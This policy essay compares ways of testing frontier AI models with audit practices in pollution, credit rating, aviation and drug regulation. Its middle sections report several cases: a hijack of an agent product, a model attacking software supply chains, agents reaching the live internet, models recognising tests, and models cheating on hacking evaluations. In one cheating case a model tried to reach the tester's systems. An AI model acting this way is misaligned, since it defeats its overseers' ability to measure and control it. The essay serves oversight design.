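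The Federation suggests letting federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the test. These centres have secure facilities and experienced staff, and don't depend on developers for money. This would let someone other than the author check the questions while keeping them secret. It would also add time and expense. The centres would still get much of their income from the Defense Department, so they would be more independent of the companies than of the government.

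The order gives officials up to 30 days with a model, though a developer in a hurry could offer less. Thirty days is enough for tests with fixed questions, judging by SecureBio's 18 days. It is tight for an uplift study, in which researchers compare how well people do a task with and without a model's help. NIST is taking comments on a draft guide to these studies until 22 February 2027.

Some government-linked tests are more open. In October, Scale AI published DualChem, a test meant to help agencies judge a model's chemistry risks. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), which uses CAISI's new initials, reported that the test came out of a partnership with the unit. Publication lets chemists criticise the questions, but it doesn't settle whether the test is independent. Meta, which builds frontier models, bought a 49% stake in Scale in 2025.

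### What government testers found, and what went wrong

The clearest case of a government tester catching something a developer had missed came in 2025, when CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT agent, an OpenAI product that can use websites on a person's behalf. OpenAI's engineers at first thought the product's other protections made the flaws harmless. CAISI then combined the flaws with a trick that hijacks the AI agent, and the attack worked about half the time. It could have let an attacker take over the session and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of learning about them.

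CAISI succeeded here because its testers combined expertise in ordinary computer security and in AI. The flaw was also easy to demonstrate and quick to fix. A disagreement about whether a model could help make a biological virus would be harder to resolve, because nobody could safely try it.

A second case is less clear-cut. On 28 September 2026, 25 days after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the British institute published a test in which agents worked in simulated software projects. Astra attacked the software supply chain, the shared code that many other programs rely on, without permission and more often than previous OpenAI models had. But OpenAI's own simulation had produced fewer severe warnings about Astra than about another OpenAI model, Sol. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* gives the counts as 34 for Astra in 54,218 tasks,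 or about one in 1,600, and 73 for Sol.

Both results can be right, because Astra may behave better than Sol in most settings and worse in this one. OpenAI may also have seen the problem in tests it didn't publish. But someone who read only the developer's simulation would have had a more favourable picture, which is a good reason to have a second tester who designs different tests.

Government testers also make mistakes. During a hacking challenge, UK AISI discovered that AI agents had gone onto the live internet and targeted real people and organisations. It counted 19 such actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol with its hacking safeguards off. The institute contained the problem within about an hour of finding it.

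Testing dangerous abilities is therefore dangerous, and a law that sent every frontier model to a government office would create a new place where accidents could happen. In the institute's favour, it disclosed the incident, described its security changes in October and later published an investigation of why Mythos 5 had behaved as it did, so other testers could learn from what happened.

### When a model recognises the test

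Bengio and colleagues found in February 2026 that it had become more common for AI models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in tests. A model that recognizes a test may behave differently during it, so a developer could release the model without discovering what it can do.

Testers could be much more likely to miss dangerous behaviour if a model recognises when it is being tested. Suppose a model would do something dangerous in 2% of realistic situations, and a tester runs 500 trials. If the model never recognises the test, the tester should see about ten cases and has almost no chance of seeing none. If the model recognises the test 90% of the time and behaves well whenever it does, the tester should see only about one case and has a 37% chance of seeing none.

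Reducing the chance of a clean result to 5% would take about 150 trials in the first case and 1,500 in the second. If the model detected every test, no number of trials would be enough.

Tests are hard to disguise because agents can inspect their environment. In April 2026 the British institute put an AI agent in a sandbox, a sealed-off computer environment, and tried to hide where it was. The agent still identified the institute by name, inferred who one of the human operators was, and worked out a timeline of some of the institute's research.

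Models also cheat to get a better score. The institute found cheating in all of its hacking evaluations. In its tests, a model has to find a hidden "flag" within set limits, and going outside them counts as cheating. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports rates from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, with 475 runs for each model. If the runs were independent, chance alone would be unlikely to explain that gap, but it could easily explain the difference between GPT-5.5 (11.4%) and GPT-5.6 Sol (12.6%).

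Cheating makes test results hard to interpret. A model that looked up the answer on the web will seem better at hacking than it is, but one that broke out of its sandbox has demonstrated a dangerous skill that the test wasn't meant to measure. In one case the institute had accidentally made a test impossible to solve, and a model wrote and ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's systems. Someone has to read the records of what the model did, because you can't tell from the score alone whether or how it cheated.

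These problems affect companies, standards bodies and governments, but those who can watch a model after release are better placed to address them. In real use, a model that correctly judges its situation won't think it is being tested. The developer sees most of that use, while an office that examines a model for 30 days before launch sees none. A government tester would need reports from the developer's monitoring as well as access to the model.

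### When models outgrow the test

A fixed test becomes less useful once every model passes it. UK AISI used to compare models with experts on written questions. People with doctorates or similar experience scored 48% in chemistry and 38% in biology. The best models have since far surpassed experts in biology and are catching up fast in chemistry. The tests can still show that a model has surpassed the experts, but they are less and less able to measure by how much.

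The institute added tests of whether a model can write laboratory protocols and solve problems that arise in the lab. These tests measure skills closer to what a would-be attacker needs. They are also harder to mark than written questions, which usually have one right answer, because a protocol can be wrong in many ways.

Hacking tests have become outdated even faster. The institute had published results from simulated networks built to test long attacks by late March 2026, and by early May two models had completed one of its multi-step simulations. The length of the hacking tasks that models can complete has been doubling every few months, and the pace has increased.

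How quickly can each route replace an outdated rule or test? The dates below cover some of the best-documented revisions.

| Rule or test | Dates | Time between versions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's framework | May 2025, February 2026, then further changes in April and July | 9 months, then 2 to 3 |
| Google DeepMind's framework | May 2024, February 2025, September 2025, April 2026 | 7 to 9 months |
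| OpenAI's framework | December 2023, April 2025 | 16 months |
| UK institute's alignment tests | November 2025, April 2026 | 5 months |
| California's frontier AI bill | Vetoed September 2024, new version signed September 2025 | 12 months |
| New York's frontier AI law | Passed June 2025, amendments agreed December 2025 | 6 months, but in force only from January 2027 |

The institute's alignment tests check whether a model acts against its users' or developer's intentions. They changed about as quickly as the companies' frameworks, so a government office need not be slow to update a test. The institute didn't have to negotiate with anyone or ask a legislature first. Government guidance changes more slowly, as NIST's long consultation on uplift studies shows.

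These comparisons are rough because a framework, a test and a statute serve different purposes. The two state examples also involve laws that had not yet taken effect and so were relatively easy to change. A known gap can last longer in a law already in force. Closing the one in California's incident-reporting rule, for example, would require new legislation. The state's first official recommendations on updating the law's main definitions are due by January 2027.

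Anthropic releases a new model about every three months, so one model can come out between updates to a test that changes every five months, and three or four can come out in the year it might take to change a rule. A legislature that wants to keep up should therefore leave the choice of tests to someone who can change them quickly.

Rules that can be revised quickly can also be weakened quickly. xAI took only about a month to drop the thresholds that its new model had exceeded, and Zhu found that most changes to companies' frameworks weakened them. The UK institute's revisions are easier to trust because it has no model to sell, so a company's revisions need outside review more than a public tester's do. Publishing an explanation of each change would help in both cases. With the American classified test, the public gets no explanation of changes and cannot tell whether any have happened.

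### Safety cases

A rule can avoid prescribing a particular test by requiring developers to prove their point with the best evidence available at the time. In a safety case, a developer sets out its reasons and evidence for believing that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Britain's nuclear industry introduced the first formal safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). Anthropic and Google DeepMind refer to safety cases in their safety frameworks, and the UK AI Security Institute has been working out how to write them for AI since 2024.

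A safety case for releasing a model might go like this:

1. The developer states a claim, for example that releasing the model won't meaningfully help a novice make a biological weapon.
2. It explains why this should be true. It may argue that the model lacks the ability, that safeguards would prevent harm even if it had the ability, or that the model is unlikely to try to cause harm.
3. It supports each step with evidence, such as test results or the outcome of attempts to break the safeguards.
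4. A reviewer looks for gaps in the argument and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

GPT-6 Astra shows why the flexibility is useful. Once the model had outperformed experts on most of OpenAI's biology tests, the company could no longer argue that the model couldn't help a novice. A rule requiring those tests would have added little after that, whereas a safety case would have required OpenAI to base its argument on safeguards instead and supply evidence that they worked.

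Writing the argument down also shows how many claims it depends on. If a case needs five claims to be true and a reviewer is 95% sure of each, the reviewer should be only about 77% sure of the whole case, assuming the doubts are independent. That might be enough when the risk is a minor chatbot error, but not when it is a pandemic. Adding independent safeguards lowers the risk, because if two each fail 5% of the time, both will fail only 0.25% of the time, though an attacker who beats one may have learned how to beat the other.

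Feakins and colleagues, who are experts in safety engineering, think AI researchers have borrowed only part of that field's method. In aviation, an engine is safe because engineers made careful choices from the first design onwards, and a test flight is just one part of the evidence. Safety cases for AI have mostly focused on deployment, when the developer argues that it looked for problems and didn't find enough to worry about. Feakins and colleagues want the case to start before training and continue until the developer retires the model. OpenAI's September proposal to require safety cases before frontier training continues is a move in this direction.

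They also found weak reasoning in published examples. In one, the claim that a model posed no risk of a new kind of cyberattack rested directly on test results, with no argument for why those results were enough. A case without that argument could fail, because a model that recognises tests could produce the same results and still be dangerous.

Another danger is what safety engineers call paper safety, in which a company produces an impressive document to justify a decision it has already made. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has criticised safety cases on similar grounds, arguing that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence instead of building a case for a conclusion. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case involves gathering evidence about risks throughout development. Some AI researchers have proposed that an opposing team write a "risk case" arguing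 that the model is dangerous. Feakins and colleagues note that Britain's Ministry of Defence and others considered this for their own systems and rejected it.

Safety cases could work under any of the three routes. A company can write one voluntarily, a standards body can agree on what a good one contains, and a licensing office can refuse a release if the case is unconvincing. Safety cases reduce the need to keep updating tests written into law, but they demand more of the reviewer, who can't just compare a score with a pass mark. A small office could check whether a developer had submitted a safety case, but to find a mistake in a plausible one, it would need people who could have built the tests themselves.

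## What other industries show about who tests and who pays

An expert reviewer can still be lenient. If a developer chooses and pays its tester and can hire a different one next time, the tester has a financial incentive to find fewer problems. That incentive exists whether the result leads to a voluntary certificate or a government licence. Older industries have had this conflict of interest for decades, and in one of them economists ran an experiment to see what would fix it.

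### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required highly polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit. The factory hires and pays the auditor, who visits three times a year to measure pollutants in its smoke and wastewater. The state certifies auditors, can revoke the certification of those who file false reports, and doesn't let an audit firm audit the same factory for more than three years in a row.

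These safeguards weren't enough. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Many auditors were evidently skipping some of the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state regulator to test a different arrangement. They took all 473 eligible factories in two industrial regions and chose about half of them at random for new rules:

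1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
3. Engineers from independent colleges repeated 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

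Late in the second year, the researchers also sent engineers to a sample of factories that were still under the old rules. Auditors had reported 7% of these factories' dust readings as above the legal limit, but the engineers found 59% above it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the engineers'.

Across all pollutants, 29% of readings under the old rules falsely showed that a factory was complying. The new rules cut such false reports by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at once reported more pollution at the factories under the new rules, so the improvement didn't come just from better auditors joining the scheme.

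About six months after the last audits, factories under the new rules also polluted less than the comparison group, with emissions 0.21 standard deviations lower (a standard deviation measures how widely readings are spread). A few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group account for part of this difference. When the researchers limited the influence of the most extreme readings, the difference was between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

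Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. The regulator saved its harshest penalties for factories far above the limit, so those factories had the most to fear from an honest report. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off water or electricity to about 10% of the factories. Accurate audits might have changed much less if the regulator had rarely acted on them.

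The experiment can't show how much each rule contributed, because every factory in the new system got all of them. There is some evidence that pay for accuracy mattered, since auditors reported much more pollution once it began. Duflo and colleagues also argue that the rules depend on one another. Random assignment won't help much if the fee is too low to pay for the measurements. A higher fee won't help without checks, because an auditor could keep the money and still accept a bribe. Checks are weak if factories choose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency still brings in business.

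Some proposals for AI resemble Gujarat's old system. Ball, Anthropic and the FRONTIER Act would all have the government approve private auditors or evaluators. Gujarat did this too, but its approved auditors still filed false reports.

### Credit ratings before 2008

A credit rating is an opinion on how likely a borrower is to repay. Before the crash of 1929, investors paid for ratings through subscriptions. In 1970 the agencies began charging the company or bank selling the bond (the issuer). By 2006 their revenue from issuers was close to $5 billion a year, according to Brookings. An issuer that disliked one agency's likely rating could take its business to another.

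The results were worst for securities made from bundles of home loans. Moody's and Standard & Poor's, the two largest agencies, each rated more than 10,000 of these in 2006 and 2007. *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' report on its two-year inquiry, found that the agencies later downgraded the vast majority of those rated AAA, the highest grade, to junk.

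The inquiry blamed competition for market share and pressure from the banks, but also inaccurate models and too few staff. An honest agency with a bad model could have made some of the same mistakes. Duflo and colleagues cite better evidence that payment mattered, from a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency probably had more business at stake.

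The law made the problem worse by requiring many banks, insurers and pension funds to hold highly rated securities, so buyers as well as sellers wanted the top grade. A statute also barred the SEC, the US markets regulator, from examining the substance of the rating agencies' methods, and the government gave no one else the power to check the ratings.

OpenAI's proposed ban on federal use of unevaluated frontier systems could have the same effect. An agency that wanted a particular model would want it evaluated, but wouldn't necessarily care how hard the test was.

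Researchers still disagree about how much damage the ratings did. NBER's *Evaluating the Role of Credit Ratings in the 2008 Crisis* summarises a study of 8,615 deals, which found that total losses through 2013 were under $350 billion, about 6.5% of the securities' value before the crisis. AAA securities backed by subprime loans (loans to riskier borrowers) did comparatively well. There is therefore a stronger case that issuers' money distorted ratings than that bad ratings caused the crisis.

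At a Senate hearing in January 2009, Mary Schapiro, who was about to move from running FINRA to chairing the SEC, said that issuers' payment of rating agencies was "really at the heart of the conflict problem" (Demos, *Reforming the Rating Agencies*). Congress passed a major financial reform the next year, but it did little to change who paid, according to Insurance Journal (2011). Insurance Journal also reported that the Senate inquiry wanted the SEC to rank agencies by their accuracy.

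Payment rules are easier to set before a testing industry has formed under the old ones. Outside testing of frontier models is still a small business, so the choice of rules is still fairly open.

### Why a company picks a lenient certifier

Leland's theory of minimum quality standards assumes that someone measures quality honestly. Lerner and Tirole (2006), in *A Model of Forum Shopping*, ask what happens when the seller can choose who does the measuring. They call the seller a sponsor, which could be a company selling securities or one promoting a technical standard. The game has three steps:

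1. The sponsor picks a certifier. Certifiers differ in how much weight they give to the sponsor's interests compared with quality for users.
2. The certifier studies the product and decides whether to endorse it.
3. Users decide whether to adopt the product. They know how sympathetic the certifier is, and take that into account.

The sponsor does best with the most lenient certifier that users will still believe. Users would ignore a certifier that endorsed everything. They would believe a very strict one, but it would reject too many products.

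An example shows how lenient that can be. Suppose a product's value to users is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 6. The average is −2, so nobody would adopt it untested. If a certifier passes everything above −6, the products that pass are worth zero on average, so users are just willing to adopt them. If the pass mark were any lower, users would ignore the certificate.

| Possible value to users | Lowest pass mark that users will believe | Products that pass | Products that would pass with a mark of 0 |
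|---|---|---|---|
| −10 to 8 | −8 | 89% | 44% |
| −10 to 6 | −6 | 75% | 38% |
| −10 to 2 | −2 | 33% | 17% |

In every row, half of the products that pass are bad for users. Users have correct expectations on average, but the certificate leaves them no better off than if they had adopted nothing, and the sponsor gets all the benefit of the test.

The table also shows that sponsors whose products look better from the start can use more lenient certifiers. Among AI developers, the company with the best reputation for safety could use the most lenient tester, while a newcomer would need a strict one to persuade anybody.

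Sponsors can also attract users with concessions, such as a lower price. Lerner and Tirole find that a sponsor must concede more than it would like if only some kinds of certifier are available. For AI, a concession could be a stronger safeguard, so a government or standards body that approved only strict testers might get better safeguards as well as more honest reports.

In their model, though, regulation can't improve on private choices for products that are only mildly attractive, and partial regulation makes society worse off when the product is attractive. One plausible reason is that a sponsor forced to use a stricter certifier may take back some of its concessions. A rule about who tests a model might do similar harm if developers responded by cutting safeguards the rule didn't cover.

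The model overstates how much users' doubts would keep frontier AI tests strict. Sponsors need users, so they choose the most lenient certifier that users will believe. But business customers mostly worry about harm to themselves. Their doubts limit how lenient the tests for coding errors can be, but hardly limit the tests for catastrophic risks.

Underwriters Laboratories avoided part of this problem because the insurers that backed it also paid for fire damage. No one yet has the same role for an AI catastrophe.

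### The Boeing 737 MAX

Licensing puts a government agency in charge, but the company seeking the licence may still pay the people who check its product. In the United States, a new aircraft design can't carry passengers until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies it. The FAA has long delegated much of the checking to manufacturers' employees, who act on its behalf while the manufacturer pays them.

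The FAA certified the 737 MAX in March 2017. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes a faulty sensor triggered MCAS, new software that automatically pushed the plane's nose down. Boeing had designed MCAS to act on a single sensor, and most pilots didn't know the software existed.

*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, 2020) reports that the FAA came to delegate most of the plane's certification tasks to Boeing. It delegated 28 of 87 tasks in 2013, and by November 2016, four months before it approved the plane, it had delegated 79 of 91. The FAA office that supervised Boeing had about 45 staff, including 24 engineers, to oversee around 1,500 Boeing employees with delegated authority.

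In a survey Boeing ran in 2016, 39% of those employees said they had felt "undue pressure". That year, one of them raised concerns inside the company about MCAS activating repeatedly and about faulty sensor data, both of which contributed to the crashes. The concerns didn't reach the FAA, and no rule required the employee to pass them on.

In a simulator, one of Boeing's test pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and called the outcome "catastrophic". Federal guidance was based on pilots responding within four seconds. Boeing did not tell the FAA about the test, and was not required to.

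Democratic staff wrote the House report, and Republicans on the committee called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. But the Department of Transportation's independent watchdog, the Office of Inspector General, reached a similar view of delegation in 2021. It found that Boeing's arrangements didn't ensure that its employees acting for the FAA were adequately independent, and that the FAA didn't fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash.

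The watchdog concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process. This is more troubling for supporters of licensing than a broken rule would be. Boeing hadn't classified MCAS as critical to safety, so the FAA gave the software less attention. If an AI developer decides for itself which abilities are dangerous, its model could likewise pass every required test while a dangerous ability goes untested.

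More independent staff wouldn't have fully solved the problem either, because FAA managers sometimes overruled their own experts in Boeing's favour, for instance about protecting a rudder cable on the MAX. A licensing office needs some way to protect its engineers from their superiors as well as from the company.

Delegation doesn't always fail this badly. The FAA has relied on it for more than 50 years, and US airlines had one passenger death from 2010 to 2018. The system was meant to let manufacturers' employees, who know their aircraft best, check the familiar, low-risk parts while the FAA checked anything new. Frontier AI has few familiar parts, so a licensing office that followed the same principle could delegate very little.

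Licences and private standards can thus both rely on testers with a conflict of interest. Boeing employed the people who tested its aircraft, and the rating agencies depended on fees from the issuers they rated. Requiring a government licence for each AI model would change who approves its deployment, but if the government accepted the developer's own tests, the developer would still be the one determining whether the model was safe.

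### What drug trials find out

Drug companies also pay for the trials of their own products, yet those trials regularly produce results the companies didn't want. A required test can evidently be useful even when the tester has a conflict of interest, if the test is demanding enough.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally approves a drug only after three phases of testing. A phase 2 trial involves a few hundred patients and often measures something indirect, such as a laboratory value. A phase 3 trial involves up to about 3,000 patients and generally measures how they feel, function or survive. In the strictest trials, patients are randomly chosen to get the drug, and neither patients nor doctors know who got it, which makes it much harder for a company's hopes to bias the results.

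The FDA's *22 Case Studies* (2017) describes products that had promising results in phase 2 but disappointing results in larger phase 3 trials. The phase 3 trial didn't confirm that the product worked in 14 cases, that it was safe in one, or either in seven. Two products increased the frequency of the problem they were supposed to prevent.

For example, the early result for brivanib, a liver cancer drug, was true but measured tumours instead of survival. In phase 2, tumours were stable in almost half of the patients. A phase 3 trial then compared brivanib with the existing drug in more than 1,100 patients. Patients on brivanib typically survived 9.5 months, compared with 9.9 months on the existing drug, and had worse side effects.

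The FDA picked these cases to make a point, so they don't show how often phase 3 results differ from earlier ones. The agency also had a reason to defend its trials at the time, because BioPharma Dive had reported that several critics of slow approval were rumoured candidates to run it. But *Failure of Investigational Drugs in Late-Stage Clinical Development* found that roughly half of the drugs that enter late-stage trials fail, mostly because of problems with safety, effectiveness or both.

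Companies might run some of these trials even if no law required them, since doctors and insurers want evidence, but they would have less reason to report the failures. The same study found that most trials of failed drugs never appear in peer-reviewed journals.

Testing drugs before approval also delays the ones that work, which harms patients who would have benefited from them. The FDA's 22 cases are no basis for estimating that harm, because the agency chose only products with disappointing phase 3 results and left out effective drugs that reached patients late.

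An AI licensing office could leave the same gap if it reported only the dangerous models it stopped. It would also need to publish how long it delayed harmless ones.

The FDA can approve some drugs for serious illnesses sooner, on early evidence, if the company keeps studying them afterwards. Releasing an AI model only to vetted users at first could work similarly, with wider access once monitoring had shown how they used it.

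Most AI safety tests are closer to phase 2 drug trials than to phase 3. A set of virology questions is an indirect measure, as tumour size was for brivanib. An uplift study, in which people try a task with and without the model, measures something much closer to the harm. It is also slower and more expensive, so few developers will run a large one unless someone requires it.

### Rules for a market in AI testers

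The incentive to be lenient comes mainly from the developer's power over the tester's income. A standards body could remove much of that power through its membership rules, and a government could do so by law. Gujarat's rules translate fairly directly:

| Rule | Incentive it removes | What could go wrong without the other rules |
|---|---|---|
| Someone other than the developer assigns testers at random from a qualified list | Leniency no longer wins the next contract | A badly paid tester cuts corners |
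| Developers pay into a common fund, which pays a flat fee | A good result earns the tester nothing extra | A tester takes the fee and does little |
| A second tester repeats a random sample of the work | A careless or dishonest report may come to light | A reputation for leniency still attracts developers |
| Accurate testers earn more or get more work | Careful work pays better than quick work | Developers offer more than the bonus for a good report |

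Thorough tests of AI models are expensive, so testers paid a low flat fee would stop early and understate what a model can do. The fund should therefore cover a stated amount of computing power and staff time.

Checks are much more effective when the developer doesn't choose the tester. Suppose a lenient report brings a tester $2 million in later business if nobody notices, and a second tester checks 20% of reports and always catches leniency. The penalty must then exceed $8 million to make leniency unprofitable, because an 80% chance of gaining $2 million offsets a 20% chance of losing $8 million. A penalty that large could bankrupt a small tester. Assigning testers at random removes most of the $2 million gain from leniency, so a far smaller penalty would be enough.

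Testers could have other ties to developers, such as consulting work or the hope of a job. Meta's 49% stake in Scale AI would be another if Scale tested Meta's models. The rules would have to ban the closest ties and make testers disclose the rest.

In 2008, New York's attorney general got the credit rating agencies to agree to take their fees upfront, so that an issuer couldn't withhold payment over a bad rating. But the issuer could still go to a different agency next time. Similarly, if a standards body fixed AI testers' fees but let developers choose among the testers, a developer could still switch testers after a bad result.

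### Where the comparisons fail

In the first year of the experiment, Gujarat had 42 audit firms and hundreds of factories. Frontier AI has a handful of leading developers and few outside testers qualified to examine them. If each model were randomly assigned to one of four testers and a developer released four models a year, each tester would have a 68% chance of examining that developer at least once a year. Testers and developers would get to know each other well, and a person who criticised a model might later want a job with the company that built it. A public tester with its own budget, such as the UK AI Security Institute, may be more practical than a market with so few members.

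AI products also change much faster than drugs. Phase 3 trials of one schizophrenia drug followed patients for a year or more, and Anthropic would release about four models in that time. A drug is the same molecule after its trial as before, but a developer may change a model between the test and the release, as OpenAI did after SecureBio's first findings.

Reviewing only what has changed saves time but can miss wider effects. Boeing certified the 737 MAX as a modified version of a 1967 aircraft, and an international panel of aviation authorities warned that a review limited to the changes could miss their effects on the whole aircraft and its crew. Experts disagree about whether a full new certification would have caught the problem. The thresholds for re-evaluating updated models in OpenAI's blueprint could leave the same gap if a small update affected behaviour that no threshold covered.

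The hardest difference to overcome is that AI has no settled test. The engineers in Gujarat used the same instruments as the auditors, so a disagreement usually meant that an auditor was wrong. Credit raters eventually learn which borrowers defaulted. But nobody can safely settle a disagreement about whether a model could help cause a pandemic, so paying testers for accuracy could just reward them for agreeing with each other.

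Even a settled test can mislead if the subject knows when it is happening. Factories in Gujarat knew the dates of their audits and could have run their pollution controls harder on those days, but the engineers who checked the readings came unannounced. It is harder to carry out an unannounced check on an AI model that can recognise a test.

Planting faults would allow testers' work to be checked against at least some known answers. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical scheme in which the person who hired a monitor secretly changes something and sees whether the monitor reports it. For AI, a government laboratory could train a model to have a hidden but harmless ability, send it to testers alongside real models, and record who found it. That would show which testers search thoroughly, though a tester who finds every planted ability could still miss a dangerous one that nobody thought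 to plant.
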